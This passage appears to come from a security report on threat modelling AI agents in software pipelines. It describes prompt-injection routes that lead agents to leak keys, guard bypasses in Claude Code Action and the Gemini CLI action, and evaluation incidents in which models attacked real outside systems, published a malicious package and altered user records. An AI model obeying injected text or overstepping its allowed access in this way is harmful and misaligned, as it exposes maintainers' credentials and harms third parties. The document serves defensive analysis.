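| Simulator | Live successes it predicted | Live successes it missed | Live failures it predicted would succeed | Agreement with live results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
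| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agree with the live results more often than AgentDojo does, but only because most of the attacks failed. A program that always output "safe" would also agree with them 79.7% of the time.

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked the stored token that a model would find on a real runner. When the model followed an instruction to look for it, the command returned nothing, so the simulators recorded a failed attack even though the model had obeyed. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it let the model read a credential that a real sandbox removes, or send data over a connection that the real network rules block.

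The size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose their attacks. Six of the ten in the suite needed something that exists only on a live runner, and two more depended on the simulator omitting a real obstacle. A suite drawn from ordinary office tasks would have shown a smaller gap. Isbarov and colleagues say that these benchmarks were not designed for software pipelines, and that a simulator with a realistic runner would do better.

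Simulation is still a quick way to test how the model reacts to a given text. GitInject's offline mode rebuilds the prompt from the workflow file and calls the model directly, in under five seconds. A live run then tests everything else. From the simulated result alone, an analyst learns something about the last row of the table of conditions but very little about the others.

### What each countermeasure costs

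Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four target the reviewer's judgement, four target credentials, and one runs up the bill. They also gave each configuration five review tasks without attacks to measure how much the defences reduced useful work.

| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
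| Keep the job's token off the disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Take away the agent's shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Give the agent advisory powers only | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Token off the disk, no shell commands and no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The same three, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

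One line in the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`, keeps the token off the disk and had no downside in these tests. It is worth adding to any workflow that doesn't need the stored token, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the agent's key for its model. Taking away the agent's shell commands stopped the tested thefts of that key too, but the agent then failed the one legitimate task that needed a command line.

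None of this helps much against a manipulated review, which needs neither a command nor a credential. Limiting the agent to an advisory role usefully stops it from merging the change itself, but all four misleading reviews were still just as misleading to the maintainer who read them.

Deleting Markdown files comes closest. It removed the three judgement attacks that used instruction files, but not the one that used the description. Several of the tested models resist that attack, so a project could combine the deletion with one of those models and block every judgement attack in this suite, though its protection would rest partly on the model's refusal. The deletion also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation, and instructions can come in other formats. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from non-Markdown files, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in two programming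 languages. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes, but they point out that the companies behind the agents decide which files an agent takes instructions from, and the list grew during their study.

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack in the suite because none of the attackers was trusted, but it also excludes honest strangers. The loss of one task in five is specific to this set of tasks, and a project that receives most of its patches from newcomers would lose most of its automated reviews. Requiring a maintainer's approval involves a similar tradeoff. No attack can start until the maintainer approves the run, but the agent then reads the same text with the same powers as before.

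### Guard failures in Claude Code Action

GitInject did not test restoring the instruction files from the main branch, which would keep the project's guidance and discard the contributor's version. Anthropic adopted this for some files after an earlier flaw. Tenable's security advisory *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which rates the flaw as medium, explains that the action fetched the contributor's branch and loaded settings from it. Those settings could define tool servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, and the action enabled them all without asking. The source was therefore a settings file in a pull request, and the effect was the attacker's code running on the runner, within reach of the workflow's secrets.

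An attacker could use this path without persuading the model. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the attacker needed only an open pull request and either a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action on it. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, records the fix in version 1.0.74, which restores the `.claude` folder and the tool-server settings from the main branch before Claude starts. The entry does not mention `CLAUDE.md`, the file that carried the attacks in GitInject.

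The action's check on callers failed in January 2026. RyotaK found that it accepted every GitHub App, whatever the app's permissions. This bypass worked by default in workflows that give Claude a prompt of their own, whereas the ones Wiz described later needed a maintainer to have loosened a setting. Anthropic ran such a workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed the action's code there, and the change would have reached the projects that use it. Within four days, Anthropic changed the check to refuse apps unless a maintainer allows them.

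RyotaK then reported that Anthropic's official example for issue triage allowed every user, and that many projects had copied it. Anthropic's documentation had described that setting as risky and suitable only for very limited permissions, such as editing issues. RyotaK objects that editing issues gives considerable power, because the holder can alter what a maintainer wrote before another agent reads it. Several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed until April. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, and removed credentials from the environment of the programs that Claude starts. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10. RyotaK counts around 50 separate reports to Anthropic of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, and advises against opening the action to outsiders even with few permissions.

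The last of those measures had a gap. Microsoft found that Claude's tool for running commands worked in an isolated environment without the credentials, but its tool for reading files ran in the main process, which still had them. In a laboratory workflow with the protection switched on, text from an outsider led Claude to read and reveal its own API key, and GitHub's secret scanner did not detect the key in the output. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code by blocking the file-reading tool from a set of sensitive system files. As Microsoft describes it, the fix does not move the tool into the isolated environment, so it depends on the list of blocked files being complete.

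Microsoft's search for the gap also shows that failed live attacks can make a flawed guard look sound. Its researchers first had an AI model probe the running system for an hour, but the model found nothing useful. They found the flaw only after giving a model the code of the action and of the software underneath it.

### Guard failures in Google's Gemini action

Google fixed Gemini CLI's triage workflow after Aikido's report in 2025, but by April 2026 an outsider could exploit it again. In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) describes research by Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The workflow let Gemini act without asking for confirmation and relied on a list of permitted tools to limit what it could do. In that automatic mode, Gemini CLI ignored the list's restrictions on individual commands, so if a maintainer permitted one harmless command, the agent could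 run any command.

The workflow's maintainers had seen some of the danger and withheld the GitHub token from the agent's step, with a comment explaining why. But the fetching step had already left a copy on the disk. That token could not change the project's code, but it could start other workflows, including one with permission to write to it. This route gave an attacker control of a repository whose releases go to every user of Gemini CLI. When analysts list what a job can write, they should therefore also list the jobs its token can start.

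In Draco, a live Google repository, a public issue led the agent to publish its Gemini key and some cloud credentials, which Pillar erased and reported at once. For Gemini CLI, Pillar copied two workflows into its own organisation and showed the whole route from an issue to a change in the main code, but it weakened the agent's standing instructions to demonstrate the later steps. Together the two tests make a strong case, although neither shows both the original Gemini CLI prompt failing and the code changing. Pillar found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories.

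Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the day after the first report and published fixes on 24 April. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), which carries Google's advisory, gives a severity of 10, the maximum. It covers the tool-list flaw and a separate one found by Elad Meged of Novee Security. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted its working folder, including any settings there, which a contributor could have written. Version 0.39.1 applies the tool list in automatic mode and requires somebody to mark the folder as trusted.

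Both repairs leave part of the work to maintainers. Google warns that some workflows may fail silently until their owners adjust the list of tools, and an owner in a hurry may permit too much. Lisichkin points out that if the list permits a command for reading files, any credential stored in a file is still exposed. The folder check also depends on the maintainer, because Google's advice for workflows that handle untrusted input is to follow its hardening guide and then mark the folder as trusted. The protection is therefore only as good as the maintainer's hardening. The action normally uses the latest version of Gemini CLI, but a project pinned to an older version keeps the old behaviour until somebody changes the version number.

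In August, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described another attack that started from the same kind of issue. The runner also held a file with cloud credentials in plain text. The account they belonged to could impersonate other accounts, and Pillar's researchers used one of these to gain edit access to a Google Cloud project. Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage, so the damage there would have been small. But the excessive permission came from setup code that Google supplied with the action and recommended to its users. Another project that had run this code could have the same permission on a cloud account that held far more than triage data, and its workflow file would not show it.

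## Threat category lists such as STRIDE

Before tracing a path, an analyst has to know which sources and effects to look for. A threat category list helps by naming general kinds of harm, so that the analyst can ask how each could happen in the system. Adam Shostack divides threat modelling into four questions, which *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. Lists mainly help with the second question. PRISM's labels also form a list, but they classify how information flows through a model call, not what harm could follow.

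### STRIDE applied to an issue-triage agent

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six categories.

| Category | Meaning | A question about an issue-triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody else | Could a stranger register an app whose name passes the check on who may start the agent? |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Could the triage job alter a cache that the release job loads? |
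| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | If the agent posts something harmful, do the records show which text it had read? |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to people who should not see it | Could the agent put a key or a private file in a public comment? |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Could a flood of issues use up the project's budget for model calls? |
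| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | Could a stranger's issue make the agent relabel other people's issues? |

A trace is most likely to miss repudiation, because no attacker-controlled value flows into a missing log. Missing records mattered in the Cline case, where Bargury had to recover the hostile issue's original title from a public archive. A team that had considered repudiation might have kept a copy of every prompt.

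In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst checks each element of a data-flow diagram against the threat categories that apply to its type. For a data store, one of these is information disclosure. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst instead considers each data flow together with the elements at both ends.

STRIDE has no category for prompt injection because its six categories are effects, and prompt injection is a method that can produce several of them. An experienced analyst may think of prompt injection when asking how a stranger could gain the agent's powers, but a beginner may not.

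### Four ways to adapt the list

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe tool use. This makes prompt injection hard to overlook, but it mixes methods with effects. If a hostile issue makes an agent publish a key, the attack belongs under both A and information disclosure, so two analysts could file it differently. ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three image-reading models examine a system diagram, and a fourth combines their answers.

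*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six categories but reinterprets them. (An earlier method by Mauri and Damiani has the same name.) Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, and tampering becomes poisoning its data. Repudiation becomes the loss of records that link an output to its origin. Information disclosure becomes recovering training data, denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. These meanings suit a company that trains or hosts a model. A triage workflow usually calls somebody else's model, and the workflow's keys are at more risk than the model's training data. An analyst who used only the new meanings would miss the leaked keys and false bot accounts of the earlier cases, so the AI version should supplement the original.

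MAESTRO, a framework promoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model through the agent framework and deployment infrastructure to the ecosystem of other agents and services. According to *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), the worst attacks start in one layer and continue into others. The analyst therefore looks for connections between layers as well as flaws within each one. This is closer to tracing than STRIDE is, but the layers can be hard to tell apart. The article itself places the agent's use of tools in layer 3 in some passages and layer 4 in others.

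OWASP's list for agentic applications instead names ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give them as:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure inter-agent communication
8. cascading failures
9. human-agent trust exploitation
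10. rogue agents

The ninth entry in OWASP's list covers an agent whose confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. It would prompt an analyst to ask about manipulated code reviews, which a search for dangerous operations misses. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the aims they serve, called tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, and MITRE has since expanded the catalogue. That version also added a field showing the evidence behind each technique, which helps readers distinguish methods that have worked only in research from better-established ones. Without this field,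 every technique in the long list would look equally credible.

### What the developers tested

The papers introducing these methods give little evidence that the methods help people find flaws. Bandara and colleagues trained ASTRIDE's image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. The reported results are example outputs and training curves, which show signs of overfitting. After training, one model named context poisoning and unsafe tool use as well as prompt injection, so it had learned to use the new category. But the paper gives no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how often the answers were right.

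Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz applied STRIDE-AI to one chatbot in a test environment. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, before and after adding input cleaning and delimiters around outside text, and the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The drop measures the effect of those defences. It doesn't show that the STRIDE-AI categories helped anyone find the weakness, since prompt injection was already the best-known risk of such chatbots. The paper leaves a study with several assessors to future work.

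Leath and Huang report scanning one sample agent with TITO, their tool for applying MAESTRO. The scan found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most informative finding was a route from a user's message through the model to a command line, with no check along the way. An ordinary taint trace could have found the same route, and Leath and Huang don't say which findings depended on MAESTRO's layers.

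### Do analysts find more, and do they agree?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply the original STRIDE, and found it rather slow and prone to missing threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the per-element and per-interaction versions. Teams using the per-interaction version did better, but not significantly, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024).

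*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, shows a different weakness. A team using STRIDE listed 27 threats, while a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that focuses on the most important risks, listed 13. All 13 eSTRIDE threats were correct, compared with 12 of the STRIDE threats. The other 15 STRIDE threats were too vague to judge. For one of these, the team wrote that an attacker could hack a phone but didn't explain how. With only two teams, the study can't establish which method is better, but it shows that a longer list of threats may contain no more usable findings.

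*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant independent test for AI systems. The study applied three AI-specific methods to one company's system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports, and compared the results with OWASP's list for language-model applications, which is separate from its agentic list. Nine of the list's ten categories applied to the system. The STRIDE-based method covered three and missed prompt injection, while the other two methods covered four each. All three missed improper output handling and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs. Missing improper output handling is serious for pipelines because that category includes the Prompt-to-Script flaws that made up most of TaintAWI's confirmed cases. However,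 the study measured how many OWASP categories each method covered, not how many real flaws it found.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared MAESTRO with STRIDE on a protocol that lets agents make payments. The researchers used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a system description. Its 124 entries covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly and added no new ones. Two outside annotators confirmed that the other 16 threats were valid and distinct. This favours the MAESTRO catalogue, but the researchers had studied the protocol in depth, whereas the program ran once on each of five designs. The extra threats may reflect that effort more than MAESTRO's layers. The researchers also considered including ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI, but found no public materials for reproducing either method's analyses.

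How much analysts agree depends heavily on the task. In the same study, eight experts scored threats that the researchers had already written, and their ratings led to the original severity band 92.5% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the experts would have found the same threats themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on agents, comes closer to testing this. Its two coders read the same literature and recorded 367 different attacks between them, but only 164 appeared in both sets. They gave the shared attacks the same main category 79% of the time. The coders were summarising papers, not modelling a system, but the result suggests that finding the same items may be harder than labelling them consistently.

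Even labelling can be difficult when categories overlap. For example, an attacker may expose a hidden prompt to write a better injection, so the same incident fits two categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead that list, used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into its candidate categories. On a separate set of 46 agent incidents, the sorting reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

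No published experiment appears to have compared how many real flaws analysts find in the same AI pipeline with and without one of the newer lists. The claim that these lists improve threat modelling therefore rests mostly on expert judgement.

### Can a flow inside a prompt be secure?

Any method based on trust boundaries must make some assumption about the data flows inside them. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) model a medical assistant in which an orchestrator connects patients' questions, health records and outside services to a language model. The orchestrator is a program that plans tasks and prepares prompts. They use STRIDE-per-element and draw eight trust boundaries. They treat flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths, and assume that flows within one are secure because the components there trust each other.

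With ordinary components, this assumption saves a lot of work at little risk. But suppose an outside knowledge base returns a page containing hidden instructions. The analyst examines the page where it crosses the boundary into the orchestrator. Inside, the orchestrator stores the page and passes it to its planner, which puts it in a prompt. Every component works correctly and nobody tampers with the flow between them, so their trust in one another is enough to ensure reliable delivery, but theiteme delivered is still the attacker's text and isn't safe. Within the prompt, the analyst doesn't even have a separate flow to examine, because the model reads the page and the hospital's instructions as one sequence.

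Nagaraja and Bahsi rate prompt injection, including instructions hidden in knowledge bases, as the most likely route to a wrong diagnosis, scoring it four out of five. They had supplemented STRIDE with entries from ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models, which helped them identify a threat they might have missed by looking at the boundaries alone. But the assumption may have affected other scores. They rate attacks on the orchestrator, including poisoning of its stored data, at two or three, partly because the attacker often needs internal access. An outsider would not need that access if the orchestrator fetched and stored their page.

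The analyst could instead draw a boundary around each input. The page would then cross a boundary as it entered the prompt, and applying STRIDE there would lead the analyst to the right questions. This improves the method and works well when a program enforces the boundary, as GitHub's integrity filter and Fides do. If only delimiters separate the inputs, however, the diagram shows a boundary that nothing enforces.

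Under conservative merge, the analyst should trust the model's answer no more than the page, so redrawing the diagram works only if the analyst also draws a boundary after the model call. The analyst is then applying STRIDE to a taint trace. Leath and Huang add that an agent chooses its tools while running, so the analyst can't know in advance every boundary it will cross. The analyst can deal with this by drawing an arrow to every tool the agent has permission to use.

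### Choosing effects from a list and tracing back to them

Lists are most valuable early, when a team has a design but no workflow file to trace. They also cover harms that don't depend on a tainted value reaching a dangerous operation, such as missing records or misplaced trust in a reviewer. They can also help people who are not security specialists. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers, one of whom wrote about data leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers had only read a report of the results, so this is evidence that the findings were useful to them but doesn't show that they could have produced the findings themselves.

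The best argument for traces is that other people can check them. A trace names a source, a route and an effect, which a category does not, so a colleague can point to a missing step or a guard that blocks the route. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) says its own classification of threats does not record their order or what causes what. Nagaraja and Bahsi turned to attack trees, diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal, because the threats that category-based methods produce are usually too abstract to assess.

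An analyst using a category list could correctly label the Cline compromise as goal hijack, code execution, privilege abuse and a supply chain vulnerability, but those labels wouldn't show that the triage job and the release job shared a cache. A trace can also miss this connection if its author doesn't know that the cache is a source, and it won't show that the project keeps no record of the agent's prompts.

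The two methods therefore work best in sequence. The analyst uses a list to choose the harms that matter, then traces backwards from each harm to anything an outsider can write. MITRE (2026) combined them in a similar way when it investigated OpenClaw. Its team matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the steps of the attack in order, and looked for techniques the attackers depended on. If the analyst finds no path to a harm, they should record in the threat model whether a guard blocks the path or they found no connection, because a missing connection may only mean the diagram is incomplete.

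## Where unpredictable model behaviour limits the map

Every path through an agentic workflow includes a model call, and nobody can predict exactly what the model will do with the text it receives. An attack may work in one run and fail in the next, and attackers may rewrite their text until something works. The agent may take steps that no analyst included in the map, and it can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. These problems weaken different parts of the map, but one cautious assumption largely addresses all of them.

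### When an attack works only sometimes

In GitInject's tests, the same request in the same instruction file worked against some models and failed against others. Results also vary from run to run on a single model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked at least once in a public competition. Many failed when repeated on the same model, but attacks on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, still worked again at least half the time.

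"Exploitable" can seem to have no fixed meaning for an agentic workflow because it can refer to either reachability or obedience. The map shows that a stranger's text can reach an agent with certain powers, which stays true whatever the model does with the text. How often the model obeys depends on the attack, the prompt and the model version, and an analyst can only estimate it from repeated trials.

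A handful of trials establishes very little. Suppose an analyst runs an attack *n* times and it never works. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a measured proportion, gives the highest success rate that is still plausible. At 95% confidence it is

```
upper bound = z² / (n + z²),   where z = 1.96
```

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---:|---:|
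| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |

Five runs per test, the number GitInject used, therefore leave the true success rate very uncertain. An attack that succeeds 43% of the time would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time, so an analyst who tests dozens of paths this way could easily miss one that is exploitable. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% takes about 380 runs with no successful attack. At one to two minutes per live run, that is 6 to 13 hours for one attack on one model, and the runs must be repeated when the model changes.

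Even 1% may be too high, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k        for example  1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63
```

An attack with a 1% chance of success, tried 100 times, succeeds at least once 63% of the time. An attacker who posts the same issue in 100 similar repositories has the same chance of getting into at least one, and the September campaign reached 61 repositories.

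This formula works for one attack on one path, but it gives the wrong answer for an average over many paths, as some older results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these results, which come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
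|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably arises because the 4.7% figure averages easy targets with hard ones. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of a project's paths and never on the other half. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen path have only a 43% chance of at least one success, because half of the paths can't be attacked successfully. On a path from the weaker half, the chance is 87%. An average can make a project look safer than its weakest path, which is the one an attacker will look for.

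### Attackers who learn from failure

Repeating a fixed attack measures only how a model responds to that attack. An attacker who sees it fail can change the wording and try again, so runs in which the fixed attack failed don't show how the model will respond to the new wording.

Dziemian and colleagues analyse a large test of this kind, a competition that Gray Swan hosted with a $40,000 prize pool. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios used tool-calling agents, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used agents that operate a graphical interface. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a legitimate task, and the participant wrote part of the outside content the agent would read next, such as a comment in a repository or a pull request's description. Participants could watch the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it for judging. The site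 hid the models' names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a model judged that the agent's final answer concealed this from the user. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini.

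Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. One family of 63 nearly identical texts together succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses can therefore prepare an attack against a hard one and expect it to work on others.

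The competition's success rates could be too high or too low for a software pipeline. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked for the providers' extra filters to be off, so the researchers call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attacks also succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5% of attempts) than against tool-calling agents (4.8%). But a public repository often reveals its prompts and tools in the workflow file, so a real attacker may know nearly as much as a participant did. Concealing the attack also matters less when nobody watches the run. The more robust models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, and the only reason many of those didn't count as successes was that the final answer revealed the attack.

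The competition also differs from an attack on a live project because its organisers could see participants' failures. An attacker can copy a public workflow, run it with their own key, and post an issue in the real repository only after finding a text that works. Khan tested Cline's triage workflow this way. Maintainers may therefore see no failed attempts in their logs even when someone is trying to attack their project.

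Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those were 129 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.9%. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 2.9–3.8% for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the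 time.

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each company tests different things. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent and reported results for repeated attempts, while OpenAI tested one kind and gave a single score, and Google published no injection results. The kind of agent can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The most useful figures for a maintainer are therefore those from a setting like their own.

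Resisting injected instructions is also different from refusing harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That could matter when a workflow loads a stranger's instruction file as project policy, because the model may treat the stranger's request as legitimate.

A more resistant model is worth having because it makes attacks harder and stops careless attempts, but it doesn't justify removing a path from the map. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero, and they conclude that the systems around a model need to protect it.

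### Steps that nobody drew

A conventional workflow file lists its steps in order, so an analyst can draw the map before anything runs. An agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. With ten tools, it could take any of a million possible sequences in six steps. It might follow a link in an issue, find a script in the linked repository, and run it, even though a map drawn before the run would have no node for that script.

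Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, argue that nobody can predict or statically analyse such paths. They propose checking each operation at runtime, whether the agent is receiving a prompt, using a tool, taking in data or drawing on stored context. A separate program rejects any operation that violates a policy or has an invalid cryptographic signature.

Their policy language has a property that helps with mapping. A policy has a set of allowed resources *R*, a set of denied resources *D* and further conditions *C*. When two policies apply, the program combines them as

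```
allowed    = R1 ∩ R2
denied     = D1 ∪ D2
conditions = the stricter of C1 and C2
```

Adding a policy can therefore only reduce what the agent may do. If the project's policy forbids publishing a package, no policy for an individual tool can restore that permission during a run. The million sequences are too many to list, but they all stay within the limits of the ten tools, and the analyst can list those tools and limits. Where order matters, a policy can require proof that an earlier step took place, such as a signed record that a program removed personal data before an export.

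Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every violation and raised no false alarms in 174 test cases of their own. Rajagopalan works at the security company MACAW Security. The tests show how well the system enforces a given policy, which somebody still has to write. The researchers do not try to detect malicious code, so a policy that lets an agent propose code changes also lets it propose bad ones.

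A list of tools is also a poor guide to what an agent can do when one of them is a general command line, because the agent can write and run new programs. The machine's limits then matter more, such as which files the agent's process can open, which addresses it can reach and which credentials it can find.

### Harm without an attacker

Taint analysis starts from a value that an attacker can write. Without one, no node is tainted and TaintAWI's rules produce no findings. But agents have broken into other people's systems without any attacker influencing them.

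Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three such cases. In September Anthropic added a fourth and analysed how the models had behaved. Each incident began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

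| Model | What it did to outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public registry for Python software, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and downloaded and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
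| An internal research model | Broke into neighbouring machines after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine | It used up its token budget |

Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages, and the registry removed the package within an hour. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to abandon it didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none of similar severity.

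In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but its later assessment is more critical of them. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the models were also reckless in pursuing the task.

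The assessment also gives reason not to rely on a single good run. The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. The effect of reminders was short-lived. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers told it, immediately before its next action, which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. A warning at the top of a maintainer's prompt may likewise become less effective over a long run, even without hostile text to counteract it.

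These results may not apply directly to a triage agent, because the exercises instructed the models to attack something and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it adds to released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can establish. Still, an agent repairing a failing build may also find that nothing within its assigned task works, and the build job may hold stronger credentials than the repair requires.

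A map can account for unpredictable behaviour by treating the agent itself as a source, whether or not a stranger's text has reached it. GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows framework on this basis. Its threat model assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

In Anthropic's case, the exercise's specification described the environment incorrectly, so a diagram based on it would have shown no connection to the internet, even if the analyst had started from the agent. An analyst therefore has to test important boundaries from the agent's side, for example by checking from inside the runner whether a public address responds. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

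### Assuming the worst of the agent

An analyst can map the pipeline without predicting the model's behaviour by assuming that once outside text has entered an agent's context, the agent may take any action that its tools, credentials and network connection allow. To cover harm without an attacker, the analyst assumes the same even when no outside text has entered.

Some actions make others possible, so the analyst has to repeat the step:

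```
R0     = every action open to the agent at the start
R(i+1) = R(i) plus every action that something in R(i) makes possible
stop when a round adds nothing new
```

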